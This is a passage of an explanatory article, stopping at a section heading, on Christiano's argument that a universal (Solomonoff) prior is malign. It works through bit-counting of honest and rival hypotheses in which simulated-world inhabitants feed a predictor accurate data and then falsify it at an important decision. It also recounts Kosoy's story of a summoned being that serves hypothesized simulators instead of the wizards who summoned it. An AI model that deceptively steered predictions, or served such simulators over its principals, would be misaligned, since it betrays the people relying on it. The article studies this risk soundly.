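# Can a universal prior be manipulated by simulated worlds? The argument and the counting behind it

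## Universal priors and the claim that they can be manipulated

A universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns a probability to every possible string of data, giving higher probabilities to strings that shorter computer programs can produce. The memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates Ray Solomonoff's first report on the idea to November 1960 and presents it as a way around serious problems in applying Bayes's rule. Bayes's rule is a method for revising probabilities when data arrive, but it does not supply the starting probabilities. Solomonoff's proposal supplies them for every explanation that a computer could run. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think it arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025), a tutorial,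 still treats it as the theoretical ideal for predicting anything that a computable process generates.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that this ideal has a weakness. Some of the short programs simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants might have reason to imitate somebody else's data in order to influence decisions based on it. Most of the dispute about his argument is about counting bits, so the counting comes first.

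### Programs and their weights

Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that makes a machine print another such string. The machine has to be universal, which means that it can simulate any other computing machine when given suitable code. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory could grow without limit. The description length of a thing, which textbooks call its Kolmogorov complexity, or K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a random thousand-digit number, whose shortest program has to contain more or less the whole number.

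Turning program lengths into probabilities requires a prefix-free code, a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. If 010 is in the set, then 0101 and 01011 are not. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the probability that the sequence begins with a particular n-bit program is $2^{-n}$. The sequence can begin with at most one program from the set, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. If every string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are $2^n$ strings of length n, each with weight $2^{-n}$, so each length would contribute 1.

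The universal prior of some data is the chance that random coin tosses, run as a program, print that data. With U for the universal machine and x for the data so far,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that the output of program p starts with x. The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print x if any bits are removed from the end. For any given x, the minimal programs form a prefix-free set, because a program that extends another program for x is not minimal. So M(x) is at most 1.

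Rathmanner and Hutter also derive this formula from an assumption that doesn't favor simplicity. If every ten-bit string has the same weight, 1/1,024, then a three-bit program has a total weight of 128/1,024, or $2^{-3}$, because it begins 128 of the strings, one for each way of filling the remaining seven bits, which do nothing. The same calculation works for any length. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more bits for padding.

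Some authors write the prior as a mixture of hypotheses instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, lists all the admissible probabilistic hypotheses in a fixed order, gives hypothesis number i the weight $2^{-K(i)}$, and takes the weighted sum of the probabilities they assign to the data. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and the mixture is more convenient when a hypothesis involves chance.

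### Predicting the next bit

To predict, one keeps the programs whose output agrees with the data so far, drops the rest, and looks at how the remaining weight divides over the next bit. In symbols, the probability that a 0 follows x is M(x0)/M(x). Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an exposition of Christiano's argument, uses the string 0101 as an illustration. Suppose a toy machine had just three programs:

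| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Agrees with 0101? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 000000… | no |
| 010 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 010101… | yes |
| 01100 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010111… | yes |

The first 0 in the data rules out no programs, because all three outputs begin with 0. The 1 that follows rules out the shortest program. After 0101, the two remaining programs have weights 4/32 and 1/32, so the next bit is 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some print 0101 and then nothing more. M(x0) and M(x1) can therefore add up to a little less than M(x), so we rescale them to get probabilities that sum to 1.

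The five-bit program prints the same first four bits as the three-bit program, then different ones. Those four bits therefore can't lower its weight relative to the three-bit program. It has less weight only because it is longer.

### The odds rule

Call the system that forecasts its observations with a universal prior, or with something like one, the predictor. The honest hypothesis is a program that computes the predictor's actual world and reads off the data that its sensor receives. A rival hypothesis is a program that computes a different world, whose inhabitants reproduce that data for ends of their own. Let the honest hypothesis take $L_h$ bits and the rival $L_r$ bits, and let both print the observed data x exactly. Each has probability $2^{-L}/M(x)$ after the data are in, and in the ratio M(x) cancels:

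$$\frac{P(\text{rival}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)} = 2^{\,L_h - L_r}$$

Suppose a predictor's sensor is a camera and the honest hypothesis for the camera's data is 400 bits long, a figure invented for illustration. A rival of 390 bits is then favoured by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and if these were the only two candidates, the honest hypothesis would keep about 0.1% of the probability. A rival of 350 bits is favoured by $2^{50}$, roughly a million billion to one. If the rivals are 410 and 450 bits long instead, the same odds favour the honest hypothesis. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character and fifty is about six, so a very small difference in length gives the shorter hypothesis almost all of the probability.

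Length is not quite all that counts. If there were 1,024 different rivals of 410 bits each, they would together hold as much weight as the single honest hypothesis of 400. Chance also has a price in bits. Suppose a hypothesis gives the observed data a probability of only 1/1,024 where its competitor gives them probability 1. It falls behind by exactly as much as if it were ten bits longer:

$$\log_2(\text{odds}) = (L_h - L_r) + \log_2\frac{P_r(x)}{P_h(x)}$$

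Here $P_r(x)$ and $P_h(x)$ are the probabilities of the data under the rival and honest hypotheses. The last term is zero when both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

### Which machine?

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and so do the odds based on them. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) gives the standard argument that this dependence is limited. Any program p for machine U also runs on machine V when prefixed with a fixed translator u, so V(up) = U(p). A string's shortest program on V is therefore longer than its shortest program on U by at most the length of u, and a translator in the opposite direction gives the corresponding limit for U. Because these limits are the same for every string, the choice of machine is usually said to matter only up to a constant.

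That constant can be large next to the gaps in the camera example. Suppose the translators take 100 bits each way. A change of machine could make the honest hypothesis 100 bits shorter and the rival 100 bits longer, which would turn a 50-bit lead for the rival into a 150-bit deficit. Real languages do differ on this scale. Xu collects lengths for programs that run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and finds 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes depending on the language. The spread is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, for one small object. (The figures come from hobbyists who compete to write short code, so they are upper limits and the true gaps may be smaller.)

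Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, there is some universal machine on which its description length is a single bit. They set such machines aside as unnatural and suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that no such reference machine exists yet and call this an open problem. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* treats dependence on the choice of machine as an advantage, because a designer could choose a machine on which our own world is simple. It also argues that enough data will outweigh any difference in the starting weights.

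That reassurance applies only to hypotheses that predict different data. A rival hypothesis that reproduces the camera's record exactly has the same likelihood as the honest one, so the record doesn't change whatever gap the choice of machine created between them. Any claim that the rival is shorter or longer therefore has to specify the machine.

### Running time and computability

The formula does not include running time, so a program that finishes in a second has the same weight as one of equal length that runs for more than the age of the universe. Xu lists four programs that might predict what a person types next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third runs the entire universe from its beginning and then finds the person in it. The fourth runs a different universe, whose beings have some reason to simulate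 ours, and outputs what the person types in those beings' simulation. The program for the entire universe may well be shorter than the one for the Earth, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. However, the instructions for finding one person's typing in it are likely to be long.

Schmidhuber (2002) objected to this feature because it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which conflicts with the ordinary idea of simplicity, and proposed a measure that depends on the fastest way to compute the data. Christiano's argument depends heavily on the prior not penalizing running time. If each step of computation lowered a program's probability by anything like as much as each bit of its length does, a world that computes another world in detail would have almost no weight in the prior.

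A universal prior also can't be computed exactly. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, but some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can tell them apart from slow ones. To prove that the prior can't be computed, suppose a program could calculate its probabilities. Then another program could use it to print, at each step, whichever bit the prior considers less likely. The prior would never predict this sequence better than a coin flip, even though the sequence is computable. But a universal prior comes to predict every computable sequence with near certainty, so no program can calculate its probabilities.

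One can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight once it produces the right output. The estimate only rises, and no one ever knows how far below M(x) it still is. So the argument about manipulation concerns an ideal, and it applies to real systems only if they resemble that ideal in the relevant way.

### Christiano's claim

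A very short program can set up a large world with simple laws, and if the world runs for long enough, beings with goals may evolve in it and come to control much of it. These inhabitants, called "consequentialists" in the literature, can discover that their physics is simple and infer that a program that computes their world, and uses a short rule to output some of its features as predicted data, has significant weight in universal priors elsewhere. So they look for the places such a rule would read and write there the data of a predictor whose decisions they care about, correctly at first and then incorrectly when a decision depends on it. Christiano thought that such hypotheses probably make up the largest part of the prior whenever someone uses it for an important decision. A prior is malign if hypotheses controlled by beings with their own goals have enough weight to change decisions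 made with it.

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to illustrate how a detour through another universe could be the shortest route to something. In python^10, the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program is therefore to type a single command, exec, with each letter repeated ten times, and pass it the rest of the program as ordinary Python text. If python^10 had some security property that ordinary Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would have that property, because nearly all of them would go through exec. The analogy makes such a detour conceivable, but it gives no reason to expect that a simulated universe plays the role of exec for any actual camera.

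### Existence, weight and decisions

"The universal prior is malign" runs together three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

Such hypotheses must exist in a weak sense, because every program has some weight, including one that spells out a world, its inhabitants and their plot line by line. That program would be so long that its weight would be negligible. The more interesting case is a short program that doesn't specify the plot, which arises because the inhabitants think of it. Xu suggests that the argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all simulated worlds, because one suitable world is enough, and it only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. This is right, but whether such a world affects the forecast depends mostly on that comparison. By the odds rule, a single rival ten bits shorter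 than the honest hypothesis would dominate the forecast, while one fifty bits longer would have almost no effect.

The rivals outweigh the honest hypothesis if the total weight of all rivals that fit the data exceeds the total weight of all honest programs that fit it. This comparison depends on two uncertain description lengths, the number of programs on each side, and the choice of machine.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which starts from the assumption that the universal prior is malign, describes a case in which manipulation could easily change a decision. People give a predictor bits from a sensor and ask for the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. The forecast gives them that person's conclusions in advance, so whoever controls the forecast controls the advice. In other cases, influence is harder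 to gain. Suppose the user of the camera forecast will act if the probability of a 1 is above some threshold, and the honest hypothesis predicts 0 while a rival predicts 1. If the rival is ten bits shorter, the forecast for 1 is about 99.9%, but if it is ten bits longer, the forecast is about 0.1%, and only a user with a threshold below that would act differently. Rivals might also hold most of the weight but favor different predictions, or never depart from the truth.

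The literature treats the last two questions separately. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on Christiano's argument and its variants from June 2018 to April 2025. Charlie Steiner's 2022 post is titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

For the argument to go through, the inhabitants' strategy has to make sense in the first place, and then it has to pass five tests, in this order:

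1. Description length. The rival program has to specify a world and an output rule in fewer bits than the honest program needs to specify our world and single out one sensor in it, or at least in not many more.
2. Control of the output. The inhabitants have to be able to determine what the output rule reads, although they cannot observe the rule.
3. Counting of worlds. Simple worlds are few and complex ones are many, so the comparison of weights has to hold for the totals as well as for one program against another.
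4. Data. The rivals have to keep their weight as the predictor observes more.
5. Computing power. The inhabitants have to be able to afford the computation that imitating the predictor's data requires, and a predictor with limited resources has to be able to entertain hypotheses of this size at all.

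## How a simulated world could steer a prediction

By the odds rule, a rival hypothesis matters only if its program is about as short as the honest one, or shorter. The rival has to compute a whole extra world, but an extra layer can make a program shorter. Xu illustrates this with python^10, a version of Python that requires ten copies of every letter in a command but not in quoted text. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the five letters of "print". Using exec, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python, takes 66, with 40 for the letters of "exec" and 26 for the quoted program and the punctuation around it. Using exec therefore adds 44 characters but saves nine on every letter of the program's commands, so 100 letters of commands take 144 characters instead of 1,000. Xu adds that if exec didn't exist, the shortest way to write a complicated enough program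 would be to write an interpreter for some other language first.

In the camera example, the direct route is the honest hypothesis, which specifies our world and then a way of finding one camera in it, much like the program on Xu's list that runs our entire universe and then looks for one person's typing. The program that runs a different universe has to specify that universe and an output rule, but not our physics or the camera's position, because the inhabitants work these out themselves. If the detour is shorter, it is because it leaves these out. However, its forecast depends on beings with preferences, whereas exec runs whatever text it receives.

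### From a short program to a changed forecast

Suppose the camera faces a screen in an office. A team of engineers will spend a month deciding which program to run next and will then display its code on the screen. The camera's owner doesn't want to wait, so she asks the predictor what the camera will record in a month and runs the code in the forecast. (Xu names the choice of which program to write and run next as a decision that beings elsewhere would want to influence.) A rival hypothesis could change that code in six steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

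1. A short program computes a large world with simple laws and runs it for a very long time. Conway's Game of Life shows that very simple rules can have complicated results. This step also relies on the prior not penalizing running time.

2. Goal-directed life arises in that world and spreads. Xu thinks this is likely because evolution is a simple regularity that should appear in many worlds, and because beings with almost any goal can use more resources, so they tend to expand. This is a judgment of plausibility, not a derivation from the laws of some particular world. Life also has to arise without help. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, points out that if the program had to spell out intelligence, it would be simpler to point at the predictor directly.

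3. The inhabitants work out their physics, find that a short program could compute it, and infer that their behavior affects universal priors elsewhere. People could reason the same way about our own world. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone able to move iron to and from the Moon would control that program's predictions. It is too long to have much weight, so the inhabitants would look for shorter output rules and try to control what those read. Whether they can is the second of the five tests.

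4. They look for places in other worlds where someone uses a universal prior to make a decision they care about. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, quotes the passage in which Christiano describes this search. The inhabitants favor places where the local version of the prior gives their own world a lot of weight, because their leverage is greatest there. They then pick one place at random, with chances that reflect its importance and their leverage over it. For this to work, such places have to exist, and the inhabitants have to be able to learn about them through simulation or general reasoning.

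5. They calculate what the camera records and write those bits where the output rule will read them. No signal passes between the two worlds, and the inhabitants never find out whether anyone is using their output. What a program prints depends only on the program, so the inhabitants' actions are already part of what the predictor gets when it works out the program's output. One wrong bit eliminates the rival, so the inhabitants need to calculate the record exactly.

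6. For the day when the engineers' code is due on the screen, the inhabitants write different code. This changes the decision if the rivals that favor the new code have enough weight between them, and if the owner acts before she sees the real screen. A reply in the discussion of Xu's post makes the second condition explicit: the inhabitants can save their false predictions for important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback.

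None of these steps is certain, and doubt about them can be counted in bits, just as code length is. If only one in a thousand worlds with goal-directed life goes on to attempt the last four steps, the rivals' total weight falls by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits. Three doubts of that size add up to thirty bits. In the camera example, ten bits would cancel the lead of a 390-bit rival over the 400-bit honest hypothesis, but thirty bits would still leave a 350-bit rival 20 bits ahead.

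### Two readings of the argument

Discussions of the argument often mix up two situations. In one, a rival program in the predictor's sum predicts well for a long time and then stops predicting well. The predictor does no reasoning about simulations. In this situation, the argument has one main premise, that for some data, a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the data takes fewer bits to specify than the process that actually produced them. If this is true, the reasoner's program has more weight than the program for the actual process. The reasoner needn't have evolved, and Christiano's civilizations are one proposal for how a program could contain such a reasoner without using many bits to describe it.

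In the other situation, the predictor is itself an intelligent reasoner that is unsure whether someone is simulating it. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this with a story in her review of Xu's post. A being wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. The seven wizards who summoned it call it the Holy One and ask it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. So it studies which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to simulate, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view in particular. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains something the laws of nature don't, so the Holy One accepts it and decides to serve the simulators instead of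 the wizards.

Kosoy's story doesn't require a universal prior. The Holy One estimates what the inhabitants of the other universes would generally do, without running those universes in detail. She argues that three things matter: a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to do metacosmology, and a Cartesian predictor, whose hypotheses explain its own stream of data without representing the predictor as part of the world.

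Wyeth at first understood Christiano's argument in this second way and rejected it. If sound reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should take that into account too, and it isn't an attack if the predictor's calculations lead to the same conclusion. Wyeth partly gave up this reply after noticing that a Solomonoff predictor's prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer. Under that prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. People can rule out such sources because they know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it, but the predictor needs extra bits to do so. The inhabitants of a rival world avoid needing most of these bits because they imitate only the data of decision makers. So the rival world gets an advantage from what looks like a mistake in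 the predictor, and it doesn't follow that we should share the predictor's conclusion. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

How people read the argument affects what they conclude about real systems. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one person treats it as a case of an "optimization daemon", an optimizer with its own aims that arises inside another system under heavy optimization. Someone in the same thread defends the argument as relevant because such problems will probably occur in practice. Another commenter pictures an agent with a built-in "where am I?" module, which works out the agent's likeliest location among all possible worlds and then acts on the answer without question. This commenter doubts that real AI systems will contain such a module, and so considers the argument irrelevant to them. Both views could be right, since they concern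 different things.

The readings also suggest different remedies. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, someone proposes that an agent with a better decision theory would refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them with no reason to simulate it. This makes sense for the Holy One, who knows she may be dealing with simulators and can consider how to respond. It is harder for the camera's owner to apply, because he sees only some code in a forecast and doesn't know there is anything to refuse. Another participant raises a similar objection, that malign hypotheses are just beliefs about the world to the agent. Its model might suddenly predict terrible results from most of its actions, and any decision theory has to start from some model.

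For an ideal predictor with a universal prior, the two descriptions mean largely the same thing. Saying that it is confident it is in a simulation means that programs in which somebody simulates its data have most of the weight. The difference matters for a predictor with limited resources, which could not run the rival's program but might still reason about it. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that even Christiano's version depends little on Solomonoff induction, and replaces the induction with a more general argument.

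### Does turning malign take a longer program?

One objection to the first reading is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then switches must be longer than one that never switches, so honest predictors would always outweigh malign ones. Xu discusses this objection under the heading "Malign implies complex".

If someone has to write the switch to false predictions into the program, the program gets much less weight than the honest hypothesis. Suppose the honest hypothesis is 400 bits long, and we add an instruction to reverse every bit from number 618,207 onward. Naming an arbitrary position of that size takes about 20 bits, and the instruction itself might take ten more. The new program is 430 bits long, so it has about a billionth of the honest hypothesis's weight.

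However, the rival's program contains no such instruction, only the laws of a world, its starting conditions and an output rule. The inhabitants have a reason to predict well until the decision and badly at that point, so the turn comes from their plans and adds nothing to the program's length. To get the same world with inhabitants who never turn, a programmer would have to add code that restrains them. A different world might produce honest inhabitants without such code. Xu considers beings who value accurate predictions for their own sake and thinks they might do better than other programs at predicting things that matter to nobody else. If such worlds are common, inhabitants who would turn hold only a fraction of the rivals' weight, and the count in bits must include that reduction.

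The objection is stronger when applied to the target. Something has to single out this camera from all the other data sources the inhabitants might imitate, and it isn't obvious that this takes fewer bits than the honest hypothesis needs to locate the camera. If the inhabitants choose at random among a trillion data streams, they will pick this one with a probability of one in a trillion, which adds about 40 bits to the rival hypothesis. But the honest hypothesis has to pick the camera out from everything in our world that a program could read, and hardly any of that guides a decision. The inhabitants choose only among streams that guide decisions, which reduces the number of bits needed. This reduction is the anthropic update, and the answer to the objection depends on how large it is.

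### What the inhabitants would gain, and what they would pay

The argument needs inhabitants whose goals extend beyond their own world, since otherwise they would gain nothing by steering the prediction. They might want, for example, more happiness or more beings like themselves, wherever these might exist. In one of Xu's scenarios, the inhabitants get someone in another world to write a program that brings them into existence there. In the office example, this program would be the code on the forecast screen. Another scenario draws on Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct a utility function, a formal statement of goals. Humanity would then let this function control the whole future, so few decisions would be more valuable for an outsider to influence.

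Wyeth doubts that intelligent life would care enough about influence over all mathematically possible worlds, and suspects that caring about it is a philosophical mistake. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post argues that a desire to come into existence can't evolve, and adds that some minds would prefer worlds like ours not to exist. The second point hardly counts against manipulation, because such minds would also have a reason to interfere. As for the first, evolution doesn't have to produce the exact desire. Many people care about strangers they will never meet and about future generations, although natural selection probably never favored those concerns directly. It would also be enough for a minority to have such goals. If one civilization in a thousand has them and acts on them, the rivals' weight falls by a factor of a thousand, which is again about ten bits.

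Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in the prior, but it matters to the inhabitants, because they could use the same computing power for things they value at home. Xu accepts that this might deter them, but argues that the effort needed to study other worlds is relatively fixed while the number of worlds they might influence is large, and that civilizations with a lot of computing power might find it easy to study simpler worlds. Writing the output might also take little effort, because the shortest output rules have most of the weight, so controlling a few very small regions of space could give the inhabitants most of the influence available. They would need more computing power if the use of the prior in other worlds depended on precise historical details, because their simulation would then have to be very precise.

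Some inhabitants might also worry that their world exists only because someone is running it to make predictions, and that a false prediction could end the run. Someone who approximated the prior on a real computer would stop running a program once it made a mistake, so a civilization that thought it was in this position might reasonably decide to keep predicting correctly forever. The ideal prior gives inhabitants no reason to worry, since it is a mathematical sum and removing a program from a forecast doesn't destroy anything.

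Nostalgebraist raises a different problem with the inhabitants' motives. Suppose that every world is computable and that the beings in all of them use a universal prior to work out where they are. Then the manipulators, whom nostalgebraist calls con men, are in the same position as the beings they dupe. By writing false data, they spend resources to help make reality a place where beings like themselves get deceived. Everyone would be better off if nobody did this, and beings who reason alike could all see that and refrain. Manipulation is therefore worthwhile only if the con men's position differs from that of their dupes.

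A commenter replies that the difference is naivety. The dupe's predictor finds the worlds it is most likely to be in and relies on them without checking whether anyone there is trying to deceive it. The commenter and Nostalgebraist more or less agree that such predictors may be rare, and therefore so may attempts to manipulate them. The commenter thinks sophisticated beings stay away from the unfiltered prior because they know others could manipulate it. Nostalgebraist thinks such beings might use it safely, because anyone who decided to manipulate others would in effect be deciding to be manipulated by others who reason the same way.

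Xu considers a version of the commenter's scenario in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it and there is nothing to influence. He thinks this situation would not last if some worlds failed to notice the danger or couldn't coordinate. In a world with enormous computing power, for example, people might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it.

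These considerations probably reduce the number of civilizations that would attempt manipulation, but they don't rule it out unless almost all civilizations reason alike. If one in a million still tried, the rivals that imitate the camera would lose about 20 bits. The rarity of naive predictors also makes manipulation less rewarding, so fewer civilizations would attempt it, but those that did would have fewer targets to choose from. If predictors worth imitating were a thousand times rarer, each one would be a thousand times more likely to be chosen, and the rivals would regain about ten bits.

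## Description length of the honest hypothesis and of its rival

The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe, its starting state, and a pointer that finds one sensor and turns its physical state into 0s and 1s. The rival has to specify the laws and starting state of another universe, plus a rule for getting data out of it. The inhabitants' choice of which data to imitate adds nothing to the length of the rival's program, but it lowers the rival's weight just as extra length would.

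### The two totals

Suppose the honest hypothesis for the camera is 2,600 bits long, instead of the earlier 400, so that we can divide it into parts. All the numbers below are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| | Honest hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| World (laws and starting state) | 2,000 | 300 |
| Getting the data out | 600 (pointer to the sensor) | 250 (output rule) |
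| Choice of data to imitate | none | 2,600 − g |
| Total | 2,600 | 3,150 − g |

To see where 2,600 − g comes from, imagine that the inhabitants draw random programs from the predictor's universal prior and imitate the output of whichever one they draw. They would draw the honest hypothesis for this camera with probability $2^{-2600}$. But they care only about data that guide certain decisions, so they discard every program that prints anything else. If a fraction $2^{-g}$ of the draws survives, the probability of settling on this camera rises to

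$$\frac{2^{-2600}}{2^{-g}} = 2^{-(2600-g)}$$

and the choice costs 2,600 − g bits. The number g is the anthropic update, and its size depends on how many worlds contain such decisions, which belongs to the third of the five tests.

The rival is shorter than the honest hypothesis only if g is more than 550. If g is 540, the rival is ten bits longer and the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it, while a g of 560 gives the same odds in its favor.

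The rival's length has to include the bits that specify which data the inhabitants of the other world choose to imitate. Without those bits, the rival would be 550 bits long, 2,050 shorter than the honest hypothesis, and the argument would look overwhelming. But leaving them out assumes that the inhabitants are certain to imitate this particular camera, out of everything they could imitate anywhere. That corresponds to a g of 2,600 in the table, the largest value possible, since a choice can't take fewer than zero bits to specify.

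The length of the honest hypothesis also cancels out of the comparison:

$$L_r - L_h = (300 + 250 + L_h - g) - L_h = 550 - g$$

If our world took 20,000 bits to specify instead of 2,000, the inhabitants would be that much less likely to hit on it by chance, and both totals would rise by 18,000 bits. So the rival's total isn't necessarily lower just because its world is simpler than ours. A more complicated honest hypothesis helps the rival only by allowing a larger g.

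### Wei Dai's version

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth quotes a similar comparison by the computer engineer Wei Dai, who was replying to an earlier rebuttal of Wyeth's. Wyeth calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the rival world Adversaria. Dai assumes that both are deterministic, that neither branches, and that they have the same laws, P, but possibly different starting states. Adversaria's inhabitants have colonized their universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each is something like a full-scale physical copy, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. The two lengths are then

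$$L_{\text{Predictoria}} = K(P) + K(\text{start}_P \mid P) + K(\text{pointer}_P \mid \ldots)$$

$$L_{\text{simulation}} = K(P) + K(\text{start}_A \mid P) + K(\text{pointer}_{\text{sim}} \mid \ldots)$$

Here K(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B as input, and the dots stand for whatever the earlier terms have specified. One pointer locates the planet Predictoria in its own universe, and the other locates one of the copies in Adversaria.

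Dai concludes that each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria. Both programs include the same physical laws, so the laws don't affect the comparison. The nanobots and the simulation technology add nothing to the program, because they arise on their own when the laws run forward from Adversaria's starting state. The pointers should also be about equally long, since each is in effect the address of a planet-sized object in a universe with the same physics.

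This works if Adversaria's inhabitants simulate Predictoria, but the decomposition has no separate term for that. If a starting state leads to a powerful civilization that simulates anything, that civilization will usually simulate other places. Dai allows for civilizations that never run such simulations, and thinks the number of simulations more than makes up for them. But that number doesn't determine how many of the simulations are of this planet. In the camera example, the missing term is the 2,600 − g bits for the choice of data.

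Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument partly for this reason. He reduces the dispute to whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to our planet, or to the predictor on it. If the rival has to include the same pointer, Adversaria's laws only add to its length, and it must lose. He changed his mind when he saw that the rival's pointer could be much shorter, because inhabitants who imitate only decision makers consider only planets with life. He thinks this saves the rival most of the bits that the honest hypothesis needs for its pointer.

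### Bridge rules

A physical theory describes a universe without singling out any observer in it. To predict what one camera records, a hypothesis also needs what Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, call bridge rules. These specify where the observer is and translate the theory's basic quantities, such as a quantum wavefunction, into observations, such as a camera's pixel values. For an agent that acts, they also translate its actions back into physical events. The camera's owner wants only a forecast, so the honest hypothesis needs only the first translation, which its 600 bits encode.

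The predictor is Cartesian, so its hypotheses have to produce its own stream of data, which is why it needs a bridge rule. The best-known Cartesian agent is AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior over all computable environments. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely how AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its environment, and to prove that it fails in those ways.

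Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, but few compared with the full state of the universe. The camera example fits this if the laws take fewer than 600 of the 2,000 bits for our world and the starting state takes the rest. They don't calculate the bridge rule's length, and probably no one could at present. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, and naming one of them takes about 266 bits, which gives a rough figure for the address alone. The rule also has to follow the camera as the Earth moves and pick out the electrical changes that count as pixels, so several hundred bits seems a reasonable guess for the whole rule.

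Kosoy and Appel point out that the bridge rule for reading data from a computer is about as long as the one for reading data from a clump of dust, so a Cartesian predictor initially assigns no more probability to the computer than to the dust. Wyeth compares the predictor to someone who believes that mind and matter are separate and is astonished to be a thinking being instead of a rock. Such a person might conclude that another thinking being must have arranged this and had better be obeyed. Wyeth now thinks that a universal prior gives this reasoning more weight than people should.

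The rival also needs a bridge rule, and its output rule serves as one. This rule can be short because the inhabitants do the difficult work of finding the camera and working out how it turns light into bits. In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy describes simulators that use the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control. The second of the five tests is whether they can control any such features.

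In the table, the rival's output rule is 350 bits shorter than the pointer to the sensor, but the choice of data adds more than 350 bits unless g is large. If g is zero, the choice takes all 2,600 bits, including the 600 for the sensor. So the bridge rule adds almost no bits only if the inhabitants would ignore nearly everything else in our world that a program could read. If all of g comes from this selectivity, getting g above 550 requires the inhabitants to narrow the 600-bit choice of a sensor to less than 50 bits. That means caring about fewer than $2^{50}$ data streams in our world, or about a million billion. This requirement is not absurd, but it depends entirely on the 600, the 300 and the 250, which are invented figures.

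### Could the honest hypothesis use the same shortcut?

Wyeth also argues that the rival can't be much shorter than the honest hypothesis. Adversaria fills up with intelligent life, so once a program has specified Adversaria, it should need few extra bits to specify intelligence. A program that can specify intelligence can use it to find our planet, or the sensors on it that matter. He infers that the pointer in the honest hypothesis can't take many more bits than Adversaria's physics.

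An honest program could therefore contain the rival's world as a subroutine. It would run that world for 300 bits, look at what has spread through it, search our world for similar things, and read one of the sensors that they use to make decisions. Say that the instructions for the comparison and the search take c bits, and that g again comes entirely from ignoring unimportant sensors. The program's length is

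$$2{,}000 + 300 + c + (600 - g) = 2{,}900 + c - g$$

The rival is 3,150 − g bits long, so the new honest program is shorter than it whenever c is less than 250, however large g is. If g is 560 and c is 150, the original honest program is 2,600 bits long, the rival 2,590 and the new honest program 2,490. The rival is then 10 bits shorter than the original honest program but 100 bits longer than the new one.

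So the 550-bit threshold applies only if no honest program can make the same saving, and it isn't clear that one can. The search has to recognize intelligence from the raw physical state of a universe whose physics may be completely different from Adversaria's. Adversaria's inhabitants can solve this problem by thinking about it for as long as they like, without adding to the rival's length. An ordinary program has to contain a method for solving it, and nobody has written such a method. If the honest program used the inhabitants to do the search, it would depend on beings with preferences, just as the rival does.

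Even so, Wyeth's point counts against the rival having a very large advantage. Its advantage in finding the camera can be at most the number of bits needed to describe the relevant kind of sensor in some other way. His inference is informal, though, and he says he doesn't know which hypothesis needs the longer description.

### Do a few hundred bits matter?

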